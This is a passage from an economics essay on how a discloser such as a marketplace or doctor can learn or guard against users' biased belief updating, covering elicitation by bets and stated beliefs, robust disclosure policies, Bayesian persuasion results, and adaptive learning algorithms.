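The most direct remedy is to observe a second and third decision about the same claim, with stakes that the discloser knows. For example, the marketplace could offer the merchant a small bet that pays $4 if the order is fraudulent and costs $6 if it isn't. If she doesn't mind risk, her cutoff for this bet is a 0.60 probability of fraud. A bet that pays $2 and costs $8 has a cutoff of 0.80. The marketplace then finds the weakest evidence on which she accepts each bet.

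| Merchant | Ratio needed at cutoff 0.60 | Ratio needed at cutoff 0.80 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sluggish | 20.25 | 144 | 7.11 |
| Cautious Bayesian | 4.5 | 12 | 2.67 |
| Sceptical Bayesian | 20.25 | 54 | 2.67 |

The cutoff odds for the two bets are 1.5 and 4, a ratio of 2.67. A Bayesian's thresholds always differ by this factor, whatever her prior. For other values of beta the factor is 2.67^(1/beta), which is 7.11 when beta is 0.5, so the last column gives beta. The level of the thresholds then gives the prior, and the evidence she needs before holding a real order gives her real cutoff. Three thresholds are enough to tell all three merchants apart.

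The problem that Tsakas describes doesn't always prevent the discloser from learning beta. If a dollar is worth twice as much to a merchant when she has been defrauded, the cutoff odds for both bets halve, but the ratio between them stays the same. The discloser can therefore still learn beta, although it will misjudge her prior. In the original example, the marketplace could use the bets to identify the sluggish merchant even if it couldn't tell the cautious one from the sceptical one. This works only if the value of money changes by a constant factor. It fails if, for example, the merchant is more willing to take risks in one state than in the other, a case Tsakas also considers.

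Letting c vary brings back some of the ambiguity. A merchant with a prior of 0.10 who gives it half its proper weight has the same thresholds for every bet as one with a prior of 0.25 who gives it full weight. To tell them apart, the discloser has to change the prior by a known amount, perhaps by reporting that orders from a certain region have twice the usual odds of fraud. Doubling the prior odds divides every threshold by 2^(c/beta), so a discloser who has already learned beta from the bets can work out c. Without the bets, the discloser would learn only the ratio c/beta, because a merchant with c and beta both equal to 0.5 would halve her thresholds just as a Bayesian does.

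The discloser must also assume that beta is the same for strong and weak evidence, and the card experiments suggest that it isn't. Suppose a merchant with a prior of 0.25 follows the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their first experiment. Her two thresholds would be about 7.6 and 50, a factor of 6.65 apart. From this the discloser would infer a beta of 0.52, although she actually weights the evidence by 0.74 at the lower threshold and 0.63 at the higher one. It would also estimate her prior as about 0.34. With a third bet, the discloser could tell that something is wrong, since no single beta would fit all three thresholds, but finding each extra threshold takes more evidence of different strengths.

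These bets don't help the discloser tell bias from distrust of the source. If a Bayesian with a prior of 0.25 thought the system's false-alarm rate was two percentage points higher than stated, her thresholds would be 4.9 and 15.8, as if her beta were 0.84.

Using bets to learn how a user updates also has practical problems. The sluggish merchant accepts the second bet only on evidence with a ratio of at least 144, and few real facts are that strong. She may also answer carelessly when the bets are small, or use them as insurance against fraud when they are large. In some settings bets would be unreasonable, such as when a doctor is telling a patient the diagnosis.

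### Methods that recover beliefs

Tsakas proposes a way to avoid bets on things that people care about. The discloser finds a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is related to the claim but that the person doesn't care about once they know whether the claim is true. In his example, the paralysed husband may be in a drug trial, with equal chances of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but if he does, she has no reason to value money differently depending on whether he took the drug.

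She can therefore make conditional bets about the drug, and these reveal her beliefs in the usual way. Suppose they imply that, if he recovers, there is an 80% chance that he had the drug, and that if he doesn't recover the chance is 40%. The overall chance is 50%, and only one probability of recovery makes the numbers consistent:

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50

So she thinks there is a 25% chance that he recovers and a 20% chance that he gets the drug and recovers. That leaves a 5% chance that he gets the placebo and recovers. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she thinks he would recover on it with probability 0.05/0.50, or 10%. This is her belief about his recovery without the drug, which is what Tsakas wants to know. Assuming that money is worth the same to her in both states would have given 90%.

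The method needs only two elicited probabilities when the claim is simply true or false. It does require a proxy that meets four conditions:

- The person doesn't care about the proxy once they know whether the claim is true.
- Some outcome of the proxy (here, the placebo) leaves their original belief unchanged.
- They accept an objective probability for the proxy.
- They think that the proxy and the claim are related.

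Choice data can sometimes show that one of the first three conditions is false, but never that all three are true. However, the discloser can choose a proxy for which the conditions are believable. If there is no drug trial, for example, Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. A discloser who shares only true facts would have to make this true, perhaps by flipping a coin to decide which of two sources to consult.

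A more serious difficulty for someone trying to learn an updating rule is that the method assumes Bayesian updating, as Tsakas (2022) says in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an earlier version of the same work. Suppose the wife's beta is 0.5 when she reasons from his recovery back to the drug. Her answers would be 67% and 45% instead of 80% and 40%, and the method would put her belief at about 15.5% instead of 10%. Tsakas suggests using separate data to estimate how she updates and then correcting her answers. That is sensible for someone who wants to learn her beliefs, but a discloser may be trying to learn how she updates, which the correction takes as given.

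Randomness in a person's choices can also reveal information about their beliefs. If a person sees private signals and chooses repeatedly from many sets of options, an observer can infer their private information from how often they pick each option. This approach goes back to a 2016 paper by the economist Jay Lu. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, use it to identify the private information of, for example, a doctor who reads a diagnostic report before choosing a treatment. Lu has since adapted the approach to people whose utilities depend on the state, by varying the information they receive. Tsakas calls that method promising but notes that it may need a large dataset.

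These choices identify how often the person ends up with each belief (the distribution of posteriors), but not how the person got there. Suppose the sluggish merchant sees the result of the original check A for every order. A third of the time the result is positive and her belief is 0.50; otherwise it is zero. A Bayesian with a prior of 1/6 would hold the same beliefs equally often if she thought the check had a false-alarm rate of 1/5. An observer who sees only choices can't tell the two apart. A discloser knows that the real false-alarm rate is 1/9, so it might be able to, but only if it also knows that the merchant accepts that figure.

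### Asking users what they believe

Asking merchants for their beliefs is much simpler than using a series of bets. If the marketplace asks each merchant for her belief before and after the warning with a ratio of 10, the sluggish merchant goes from 0.25 to 0.513. This multiplies her odds by about 3.2, the square root of 10, so her beta is 0.5. The two Bayesians multiply their odds by 10, and their different starting points show which of them is sceptical. If the marketplace also observes what each merchant does at each stated belief, it can work out her cutoff.

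This method requires people to answer honestly and reasonably precisely, and asking them must not change what they believe. A payment for accuracy encourages honesty, but it is also a bet on the claim, so it brings back the problem of what money is worth in each state. The calculation also assumes that the merchant and the marketplace agree about the strength of the warning.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a test that doesn't need that last assumption. They measure a person's uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's belief, so uncertainty is largest at 0.5 and zero when the person is certain. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in belief. For a Bayesian, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty, so someone whose beliefs keep swinging while they remain unsure is moving more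 than a Bayesian would on average.

We can check this with the original check A. A Bayesian who starts at 0.25 moves to 0.75 a third of the time and to zero otherwise, so average movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.125. The sluggish merchant moves only to 0.50 after a positive, so her average movement is 0.0625, which is too little for the 0.104 average fall in her uncertainty. Someone with a beta of 2 would move too much, with average movement exceeding the average fall in uncertainty by 0.036.

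The calculation uses only the beliefs, so an observer doesn't need to know what the evidence was or how strong it was. Augenblick and colleagues write that the equality holds whatever process generates the signals. This is useful for a discloser whose users also get information elsewhere.

However, the test says less about the updating rule than it first seems to. For a single update, the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction equals

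(1 − 2 × prior) × average change in belief

If the prior is 0.5, the excess movement is always zero after one update, so a first update from even odds reveals nothing and the discloser needs longer sequences of beliefs. The formula also means that a Bayesian with the wrong prior can fail the test. If a quarter of orders are fraudulent, the sceptical merchant's belief rises on average from 0.069 to 0.133 after check A, and her excess movement is 0.056. She appears to overreact, although she follows Bayes' rule exactly. Base-rate neglect also produces excess movement, about 0.015 with c at 0.5 and beta at 1. The test can therefore show that something is wrong with a user's beliefs, but not whether the fault lies in c, beta or the prior.

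Noise in the reports also looks like overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin show that if each report contains an independent random error with variance σ², every step adds 2σ² to the measured movement. When a person's reports are typically off by 0.1, the noise adds 0.02 per step, which would offset about half of the sluggish merchant's shortfall of 0.042. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to the stated beliefs of AI agents. It also runs a related check of whether the current belief predicts the direction of the next change, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian.

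A discloser can estimate the noise by asking for the same belief twice with no new fact in between, since a Bayesian's belief shouldn't change. The average squared difference between the two answers estimates 2σ², and the discloser can subtract it from the measured movement. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, so this probably underestimates the noise unless some time passes between the questions.

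## Building a fixed policy that holds up under every plausible rule

A discloser who can't find out how a user updates can still choose a policy that does acceptably under every rule in the plausible set. There are five steps:

1. Fix the plausible set.
2. Decide whose payoff counts, and whose probabilities to use when scoring it.
3. Choose a criterion that turns a policy's results under the different rules into a single score.
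4. Find the policy with the best score.
5. Compare that policy with the best one for each rule, to see what the guarantee costs.

The discloser can treat rules that lead to the same actions as one rule, which can make a large plausible set manageable. In the two-check example, every user in the starting set suggested earlier for strong facts acts on a positive B, and none acts on a negative result. They differ only in whether they act on a positive A. The discloser can therefore consider just two users, one with an alpha of 0.8, who acts on a positive A, and one with an alpha of 0.55, who doesn't.

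### Solving the two-check example

Suppose the discloser wants to serve the user and scores outcomes by the true probabilities.

| Policy | Gain if alpha is 0.8 | Gain if alpha is 0.55 | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Report A | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Report B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Report A one time in five, otherwise B | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

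Under the worst-case criterion, the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case value, which is B, with a guaranteed 0.04. Mixing in some reports of A can't improve on this, because it lowers what the user with alpha 0.55 gets.

The minimax-regret criterion picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the discloser has to commit to one check, it also picks B, whose largest regret is 0.01. Choosing between the checks at random can lower this to 0.008. If the discloser reports A with probability *q* and B otherwise, the regret is 0.01(1 − *q*) when alpha is 0.8 and 0.04*q* when alpha is 0.55. Raising *q* reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 1/5.

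The discloser has to pick the check at random before seeing either result, since otherwise the choice of check would itself be evidence. The 0.008 is an average over the random choice, and the regret on any given occasion might be as high as 0.04. Mixing only reduces the largest regret by 0.002, so many disclosers would reasonably just report B.

Suppose instead that the discloser has a probability for each alpha. Reporting A is then better on average if the chance that alpha is 0.8 exceeds 80%. At exactly 80%, the two checks are equally good, and the average loss from not knowing alpha is highest, at 0.008. The mixed policy keeps the expected loss to 0.008 whatever the true chance is.

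The two criteria can also disagree without any mixing. The marketplace can't tell the sluggish and cautious merchants apart by their responses to warnings. The improved version of check A gains the sluggish merchant 0.078 per order and the cautious one nothing, while B gains them 0.040 and 0.013. B is better under the worst-case criterion because it guarantees a gain of 0.013. The improved check is better under minimax regret because its largest regret is 0.013, compared with 0.038 for B.

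### When more true information is safe

Reporting both checks does not avoid the choice, because a user can gain less from both than from A alone. If A is positive and B is negative, the true probability is 0.64, but the user with alpha 0.8 believes it is only 0.56. This user therefore acts only when both checks are positive and gains 0.04, compared with 0.05 from A alone. A Bayesian would gain 0.05 either way.

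Mark Whitmeyer proves in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* that this problem is very general. Among rules that distort beliefs systematically, which include the linear rule and Grether's, Bayes' rule is the only one with both of the following properties:

- A more informative source never leaves the user worse off, whatever decision they face.
- Whenever one source is more informative than another, there is some decision in which it leaves the user strictly better off.

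The second property excludes some special cases. More evidence neither hurts nor helps someone who ignores all of it. Other people update correctly on a true-or-false claim up to a point, but never let their belief go above, say, 0.9 or below 0.1. More information never hurts them, though some of it is wasted.

This theorem applies when we judge outcomes by the true probabilities. Whitmeyer proves another for the case where we judge them by the user's own beliefs. A rule then has both properties exactly when the new belief is a fixed multiple of the Bayesian posterior plus a constant (or the matrix equivalent, if there are more than two possibilities). The linear rule qualifies if alpha is above 0 and at most 1. If alpha is above 1, we have to cap beliefs at 0 and 1, so the rule no longer has this form. Grether's rule qualifies only when it coincides with Bayes' rule.

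The two ways of judging give opposite answers for the user with alpha 0.8. By this user's own beliefs, a positive A makes acting worth 0.05 and happens a third of the time, so A alone is worth about 0.017. Two positives make acting worth 0.25 and happen a tenth of the time, so both checks together are worth 0.025. The user would therefore ask for both checks and do worse with them. A discloser who gives users as much detail as they request would leave this user 0.01 worse off per claim.

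Both theorems require more information to be safe in every possible decision. Knowing which decision the user faces, as a discloser often does, doesn't help much. Whitmeyer shows that even for a fixed decision, more information can hurt the user unless they behave like a Bayesian who ignores some of the available actions. With two actions, such a user either switches at the correct probability or never switches. The user with alpha 0.8 switches at a true probability of 0.69 instead of 0.60, so some extra facts will hurt them.

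It is much easier to guarantee that a report is better than silence. As Whitmeyer notes, Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) show that it is for any user whose belief always lands between the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the user switches to a new action after a report. The new action looked no better than the old one at the prior, and it looks at least as good at the user's new belief. Its advantage over the old action changes at a constant rate along the line from the prior to the Bayesian posterior, so it must also be at least as good at the Bayesian posterior. An underreacting user may still miss switches that would have helped.

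(This covers linear users with an alpha of at most 1. It covers Grether users with c equal to 1 and beta of at most 1 if the claim is simply true or false. With three or more possibilities, the Grether user's belief can leave the line, and some reports can then be worse than silence.)

Overreacting users don't have this protection. The check described earlier that is positive half the time (call it C) raises the true probability to only 0.50. After a positive, a linear user with an alpha of 1.5 moves to 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 and acts. Acting at a true probability of 0.50 loses 0.10, so C lowers this user's average payoff by 0.05 compared with silence. If C were the only check available and the plausible set included an alpha of 1.5, the robust policy would be to say nothing, since no user gains from C.

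With this prior and cutoff, a user with alpha 1.5 acts wrongly on any result that brings the true probability to between about 0.48 and 0.60. The discloser could look for checks that never produce such results. But running check C and reporting it only when it is negative would be a mistake, because a user who noticed this policy would infer a positive result from silence and still act on it.

### When full disclosure is the answer

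Full disclosure avoids these intermediate results. If the discloser can reveal whether the claim is true, anyone who acts on proof gains 0.10 on average in the running example, which is the most any policy could give them. Users who won't act even on proof gain nothing under any policy. Full disclosure therefore has zero regret under every rule in the plausible set, including those that overreact, and a serving discloser who can do it has no reason to look for a more complex policy.

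However, sharing everything you know is full disclosure only if what you know settles the question. Reporting both checks leaves some cases at 0.64, and those are the cases that the user with alpha 0.8 gets wrong.

Full disclosure can also be worse for the user than a vaguer report when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of being healthy, a 20% chance of a mild illness and a 20% chance of a severe one. Compared with waiting, treatment is worth −2, 0.4 and 2 in the three cases. Its average value before any tests is −0.72, so the patient would refuse it. The patient is a linear user with an alpha of 0.5. On proof of mild illness, treatment looks worth half of 0.4 plus half of −0.72, or −0.16, and they refuse it. On proof of severe illness, they accept. If the doctor says only that they are ill, treatment looks worth 0.24, and they accept in both cases.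 The vaguer report is worth 0.48 on average, and full disclosure is worth 0.40. A discloser therefore can't assume that full disclosure is always best for the user, though the doctor may still have reason to share the severity, because the patient may want to know it for other reasons.

The more common obstacle is that the user doesn't have time to read every fact. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* models this as a cap on the number of facts an algorithm can show a person who shares its goals. The paper compares naive readers, who take the facts at face value, with sophisticated readers, who know how the algorithm selects facts and also learn from which ones it selected.

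A policy that is ideal for a sophisticated reader can be terrible for a naive one. Suppose a house may or may not have a garage, coded as 1 or 0, and needs either 0 or 9 thousand dollars of repairs. All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one of the two facts. It shows the garage when the two numbers add up to an odd total, and the repairs otherwise. A sophisticated reader can then work out both facts. If the algorithm shows that there is a garage, the total is odd, so the repairs must be zero. A naive reader who sees the same fact guesses 4.5 for the repairs. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25 under this policy, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always shows the repairs. The gap grows without limit as the possible repair bill increases.

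A robust discloser can often design for the naive reader. If sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones under every policy, the naive reader is always the worst case, so the best policy for naive readers also has the best worst-case value. This policy is also easier to compute. For a fixed cap, an algorithm can try every permitted selection of facts, whereas finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the cap is one. But sophisticated readers may do much worse than they would under a different policy, so a discloser who uses minimax regret might choose differently.

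The paper tests several policies in a simulation based on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The simulated reader is naive and estimates a home's characteristics and price. With no information, the loss is 1. Showing the same ten features for every home reduces it to 0.385, and choosing ten features for each home separately reduces it to 0.160. Showing all 43 features gives a loss of 0.236, which is worse than showing ten chosen for each home.

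I would not read that last comparison as evidence that people do better with fewer facts. Its readers are equations, and the algorithm chooses features using a loss that includes the home's actual price. It can therefore pick features that move a trusting reader's estimate towards that price, which a discloser who didn't know the price couldn't do. The simulation also casts some doubt on designing for naive readers. With three features per home, simulated sophisticated readers did slightly worse than naive ones (0.264 against 0.249), probably because their model of the housing data was wrong. Real readers who try to guess why they are seeing certain facts could make a similar mistake.

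### What carries over from robust persuasion

Most research on robust disclosure is about persuasion, where the sender wants a Bayesian receiver to act but doesn't know the receiver's preferences or outside information. The results on unknown preferences are still useful here, because a linear user behaves like a Bayesian with different payoffs. With the running prior and stakes, not knowing where alpha lies between 0.5 and 1 is the same as not knowing where a Bayesian's cutoff lies between 0.60 and 0.95.

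*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's utilities. If there are many possible states and the sender knows nothing about how the receiver ranks them, no policy gives a useful limit on regret. If the sender knows the ranking, there is a policy with a regret of at most 1/e, or about 0.37, where the payoff is the probability that the receiver acts. The sender always knows the ranking for a true-or-false claim when the user wants to act only if it is true.

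A regret of 0.37 is still large, and narrowing the plausible set helps a lot. Suppose a persuading discloser in the running example knows that alpha is between 0.5 and 1. A discloser who knew alpha exactly could get the user to act 42% of the time if alpha is 1, and 26% if it is 0.5. The policy with the smallest maximum regret does the following:

- About 70% of the time, it proves that the claim is false.
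- About 14% of the time, it raises the true probability to 0.95.
- The rest of the time, it raises the true probability to some level between 0.60 and 0.95, with lower levels more likely than higher ones.

Whatever alpha is, the user then acts about 12 percentage points less often than under the best policy for that alpha. With no limits on the cutoff, the shortfall would be the full 37 points. Many of the policies that Babichenko and colleagues find also use a continuous range of signals, because any single strength of evidence would be too weak for some receivers and needlessly strong for others. Their results assume that the sender cares only about whether the receiver acts, so they don't apply to a serving discloser.

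*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023) finds the best worst-case policy for a sender who knows users' average cutoff but not how the cutoffs vary. If the prior is 0.25 and the average cutoff is 0.60, the sender proves the claim false half the time and otherwise spreads the true probability evenly between 0 and 1. A user with cutoff *t* then acts with probability 0.5(1 − *t*). Because this probability is linear in *t*, 20% of users act however the cutoffs vary around that average. If every user were known to have a cutoff of 0.60, the sender could persuade 42%, more than twice as many.

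This setting is like a marketplace where a survey reveals only the merchants' average bias. But the average alpha doesn't determine the average cutoff. Two users with alphas of 0.55 and 0.8 have cutoffs that average 0.79, while two users who both have the average alpha of 0.675 have cutoffs of 0.77. The model also doesn't allow cutoffs above 1, so it excludes users who won't act even on proof.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, show that a sender who is very slightly unsure of the receiver's utilities loses very little, except in special cases. For example, a discloser who is nearly certain that a Bayesian's cutoff is 0.60 can aim for 0.61 and persuade the user 41% of the time instead of 42%. This is reassuring for someone who has already estimated alpha precisely. It is of little help when alpha could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, because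 the best achievable result itself ranges from 26% to 42%.

Kosterina (2022) lies in between. As Sapiro-Gheiler describes it, the sender has a reference distribution of receiver types and guards against distortions of it. That would suit a discloser who has estimated how alpha varies among users but doesn't fully trust the estimate, although someone still has to decide how large a distortion to allow. Gradwohl and colleagues list this paper and one by Feng, Ho and Tang (2024) among several that find optimal policies under different kinds of uncertainty when the receiver has two actions. It is unclear how well those policies would work for a user with three or more options.

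Other work deals with what the receiver might learn elsewhere. Dworczak and Pavan (2022) solve the problem of a sender who doesn't know the receiver's outside sources and prepares for the worst. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, work out which principles a sender must accept to behave roughly this way. Their main new principle is that the sender's worries about what the receiver might learn elsewhere don't depend on which options the receiver has.

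They also use a result from Dworczak and Pavan to argue for full disclosure. If the whole truth might leak out whatever the sender does, no policy can have a better worst case than revealing it. However, their model assumes that nothing leaks if the sender stays silent, so strictly they show only that full disclosure is at least as good as any policy other than silence. The paper is a preliminary draft, and this may change. The model also assumes a Bayesian receiver, and an overreacting user who picks up a weak fact elsewhere could be worse off in ways it doesn't cover.

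### Are worst-case policies too timid?

The statistician Leonard Savage complained of the "extreme pessimism" of the worst-case criterion, which Babichenko and colleagues cite as a reason to prefer regret. A recruitment example from Gradwohl and colleagues supports him. A job candidate has a 50% chance of being qualified and chooses what evidence the recruiter will see. The recruiter can reject the candidate (worth 0 to the candidate), offer a short contract (worth 0.1) or offer a long one (worth 1). If the candidate is qualified, the recruiter slightly prefers one of the two contracts, but the candidate doesn't know which.

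If he prefers the short contract, no evidence will ever get the candidate a long one. The worst-case policy is designed for this case and makes the evidence just good enough for a short contract as often as possible. The candidate then gets a short contract two-thirds of the time, which is worth 0.067, about 0.017 more than the 0.05 from full disclosure. But if he prefers the long contract, the worst-case policy is still worth only 0.067, over 0.43 less than the 0.5 from full disclosure.

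The worst-case criterion can also fail to give any guidance. Suppose we add a user to the two-check example with an alpha of 0.4, whom neither check can move. Every policy, including silence, then has a worst-case value of zero, but each policy's largest regret stays the same.

I think the objection succeeds against the worst-case criterion as a default but is less convincing against fixed policies in general. In the original two-check example, both criteria pick B, which is worth only 0.01 less per claim than A to the user with alpha 0.8. Even if 95% of users had an alpha of 0.8, reporting B to everyone would be worth only 0.0075 less on average than reporting A. A cautious policy also doesn't have to be permanent, since a discloser who sees users' responses can use them to narrow the set of plausible rules as they arrive.

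### Is a fixed policy neutral?

A fixed policy favors some users over others, though it can look neutral because it treats everyone the same way and the discloser can't adjust it to steer a particular person. Which users it favors depends on choices the discloser made in advance. Reporting B makes users with an alpha of 0.8 slightly worse off in order to protect those with an alpha of 0.55. If the discloser had decided that alphas below 0.7 were implausible, the same method would have picked A and left the users with an alpha of 0.55 with nothing.

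The choice of criterion also matters, as the example of the sluggish and cautious merchants showed, and so do the units. Minimax regret favored the improved check because the cautious merchant stood to lose only 0.013 from it. If her orders were worth ten times as much, she would lose 0.13 and the criterion would favor B. The discloser therefore has to decide whether a dollar lost by a large merchant counts the same as a dollar lost by a small one. Scoring each policy by the fraction it achieves of the best possible result avoids the problem of units, but it amounts to deciding that the size of a merchant's losses doesn't matter.

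Scoring by the true probabilities is also a judgement, because it assumes that the user's own view of what helps them should not be decisive. The user who wants both checks might reasonably object.

Any way of choosing facts favours someone, and so does staying silent, so none of this is specific to fixed policies. But a fixed policy has the advantage that the discloser makes these judgements before meeting any particular user. The marketplace could publish its plausible set, its criterion and the loss to each type of merchant, and a merchant who thought the set left her out could say so before the first warning arrived.

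## Building an adaptive policy that learns the rule

An adaptive policy needs to use the user's responses to tighten the bounds on their updating rule, and to limit what it loses while learning. Chen and colleagues tighten the bounds with a test of whether a linear user's alpha is above or below a chosen value. Pan and colleagues use such tests to learn alpha while still persuading the user as often as possible.

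### Testing a single value of alpha

To test a value of alpha, the discloser chooses evidence that would leave a user with that alpha indifferent between acting and doing nothing. With the prior of 0.25 and cutoff of 0.60 from the two-check example, the evidence must raise the true probability to 0.25 + 0.35/alpha. A positive result on check A does this for an alpha of 0.7, so a user who acts on it has an alpha of at least 0.7, and one who doesn't has an alpha of at most 0.7. To test 0.8, the discloser would need a similar check that raises a false alarm in 15% of false cases instead of 11%.

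A negative result reveals nothing about the user, because no linear user acts on it. Check A comes up positive a third of the time, so the test takes three rounds on average, and fewer than 1% of tests take more than 12. Testing lower values of alpha takes longer because it requires stronger evidence, which makes positive results rarer. The average is 2.4 rounds for an alpha of 1 and rises to four rounds for an alpha of 0.467.

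With more possibilities and more actions, there are many ways to leave a user indifferent, and the discloser wants the one that produces informative reports most often. Chen and colleagues first simplify the problem. If two reports would leave the tested user indifferent between the same two actions, the discloser can merge them, so it needs at most one report per action. Each report then amounts to a recommendation. They find the best set of recommendations with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The unknowns are how often to make each recommendation in each state of the world. The program maximises the total probability of recommending something other than the default, which is what the user would do with no report. It has three conditions:

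- A user with exactly the tested alpha would be willing to follow every recommendation.
- That user would be indifferent between the default and any other action the discloser recommends.
- In each state, the probabilities of the recommendations add up to 1.

If the best solution makes an informative recommendation with probability *p*, the test takes 1/*p* rounds on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that changing the reports as responses come in can't speed up an individual test. Until an informative report arrives, users slightly above and slightly below the tested alpha would have responded in the same way to every report. The responses so far therefore give the discloser no reason to change anything, and it may as well keep repeating whichever scheme is most likely to produce an informative report. Adapting helps between tests, because the result of one test determines which value to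 try next. In the two-check example, six tests in a row locate alpha to within 0.01, which takes about 18 rounds if alpha is near 0.7.

How long a test takes depends on where the prior lies relative to the evidence that would make the tested user indifferent. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **One report is enough.** Suppose a merchant thinks fraud is as likely as not, and by default asks for verification. She cancels the order if her belief in fraud reaches 0.70 and ships it at once if her belief falls to 0.30. To test an alpha of 0.5, the marketplace sends a report that moves the true probability to either 0.90 or 0.10. A merchant with an alpha of 0.5 would be indifferent after either one, so the first response answers the question.
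- **The test takes several reports on average.** Check A is an example, because only its positives are informative.
- **The test is impossible.** In the two-check example, a user with an alpha below 0.467 won't act even on proof, so no report can distinguish 0.3 from 0.4.

The impossible case could matter later if the same user faces a decision with a lower cutoff.

### Learning while persuading

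The threshold test ignores what the discloser loses while learning alpha. Pan and colleagues measure this loss as regret for a persuading discloser, who in their simplest model gains 1 if the user acts and 0 otherwise. Regret is the number of user actions the discloser misses out on compared with someone who knew alpha, so low regret doesn't mean that the user is doing well. A serving discloser who could choose any evidence would use full disclosure and not need to learn alpha.

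If the user's alpha is 0.7, the persuading discloser's best policy is check A, and the user acts a third of the time. Weaker evidence wouldn't persuade the user to act, and stronger evidence would produce fewer positives.

The discloser doesn't know this, but can find it by binary search. It starts with every alpha from 0.467 to 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half consistent with the response. The first three steps go as follows.

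| Alpha tested | True probability after a positive | User's belief | Response | Interval left | Average rounds | Average actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.584 | declines | 0.467–0.733 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.600 | 0.833 | 0.658 | acts | 0.600–0.733 | 3.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.667 | 0.775 | 0.618 | acts | 0.667–0.733 | 3.1 | 0.03 |

This takes about nine rounds and leaves an interval an eighth as wide as the original. The first probe accounts for 87% of the loss, though it was only slightly too bold. The user needed a true probability of 0.75 to act and got 0.727, so they never acted in those rounds. The third probe missed by a similar amount in the cautious direction but caused only about a 29th as much loss, because the user still acted on every positive and there were only slightly fewer positives.

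If the discloser stopped here and used the evidence that works at 0.667, the user would act 32.3% of the time instead of 33.3%. This would lose about 11 actions over 1,000 rounds, so it is worth searching further. To keep this loss small over T rounds, the discloser needs to shrink the interval to a width of about 1/T. Reaching that width by repeated halving takes about 10 probes for 1,000 rounds and 20 for a million. Any probe that is too bold loses nearly a whole action, however close it is to the true alpha, so the regret of binary search grows as log T.

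Pan and colleagues' better method, safe exploration, approaches alpha from the cautious side:

1. Start at the lowest alpha in the interval and move up in equal steps, using the evidence suited to each value, until the user declines.
2. Go back to the last value that worked.
3. Square the step size and start again from there, so the steps go from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on.

Each pass includes at most one probe that is too bold. It can include many cautious ones, but their losses shrink as the probes approach the true alpha, and Pan and colleagues show that the total loss for a pass stays below a fixed limit. Because the steps shrink fast, 1,000 rounds require at most five passes and a million rounds at most six. Regret therefore grows only as log log T.

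Kleinberg and Leighton (2003) studied the same asymmetry in pricing. A seller who asks slightly too little loses only the difference, but one who asks slightly too much loses the sale. Pan and colleagues adapt Kleinberg and Leighton's argument to prove that no method can do better than log log T in the worst case. At each level of precision, the discloser loses at least some fixed amount, either by sending evidence weak enough to risk a refusal or by staying cautious for so long that the small losses add up.

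For a realistic number of rounds, the difference may be modest. With an alpha of 0.7 and 1,000 rounds, safe exploration loses about 5.7 actions on average in this example, while a binary search that stops after ten probes loses about 7.1. Pan and colleagues' version of binary search uses 20 probes and loses about 17, because every probe after the fourth happens to be slightly too bold. Despite its name, safe exploration also begins with two probes that the user declines, at 0.967 and 0.717.

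With more actions, no single direction is cautious. Consider a merchant who can ship an order, verify it or cancel it, and who ships by default. A report meant to get her to verify fails if her alpha is too low, because she still ships, or too high, because she cancels. When the interval is wide, there may be no report that reliably gets her to verify. Pan and colleagues therefore begin with Chen and colleagues' threshold tests, regardless of the regret they add, until the interval is narrow enough for such reports to exist, and then explore safely. Regret still grows as log log T. Under some conditions this also holds if priors and stakes vary from round to round, which is closer to the marketplace's position, since some orders are riskier than others.

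### When something else is unknown

Several other papers study disclosers who must learn something about the user other than alpha. Their results suggest how much harder the problem gets outside Pan and colleagues' model.

In *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, Li and Lin (2025) consider a dating platform that has just entered Boston and doesn't know how good local matches tend to be, although local users do. The platform guesses a prior and sends a report that would leave a user with that prior indifferent. The user's response shows whether the guess was too high or too low, as in the threshold test. Regret grows as log T in general and as log log T when users have only two actions, and Li and Lin prove that neither rate can be improved. If the platform instead estimated the prior by counting how matches turn out, its regret would grow at least as fast as the square root of T.

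Li and Lin also point out that a policy designed for the estimated prior may fail badly under the true one, even if the two are very close, because persuasive reports leave the user almost indifferent between actions. Once the search is over, the discloser therefore has to adjust the policy so that it works for every prior near the estimate, which in effect makes it a fixed robust policy for a small set of plausible priors.

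A second paper, *Learning to Design Information* by Li and Lin (2025), allows for users who deliberately mislead the discloser. It still assumes that users follow Bayes' rule, so it covers unknown priors but not unknown updating rules.

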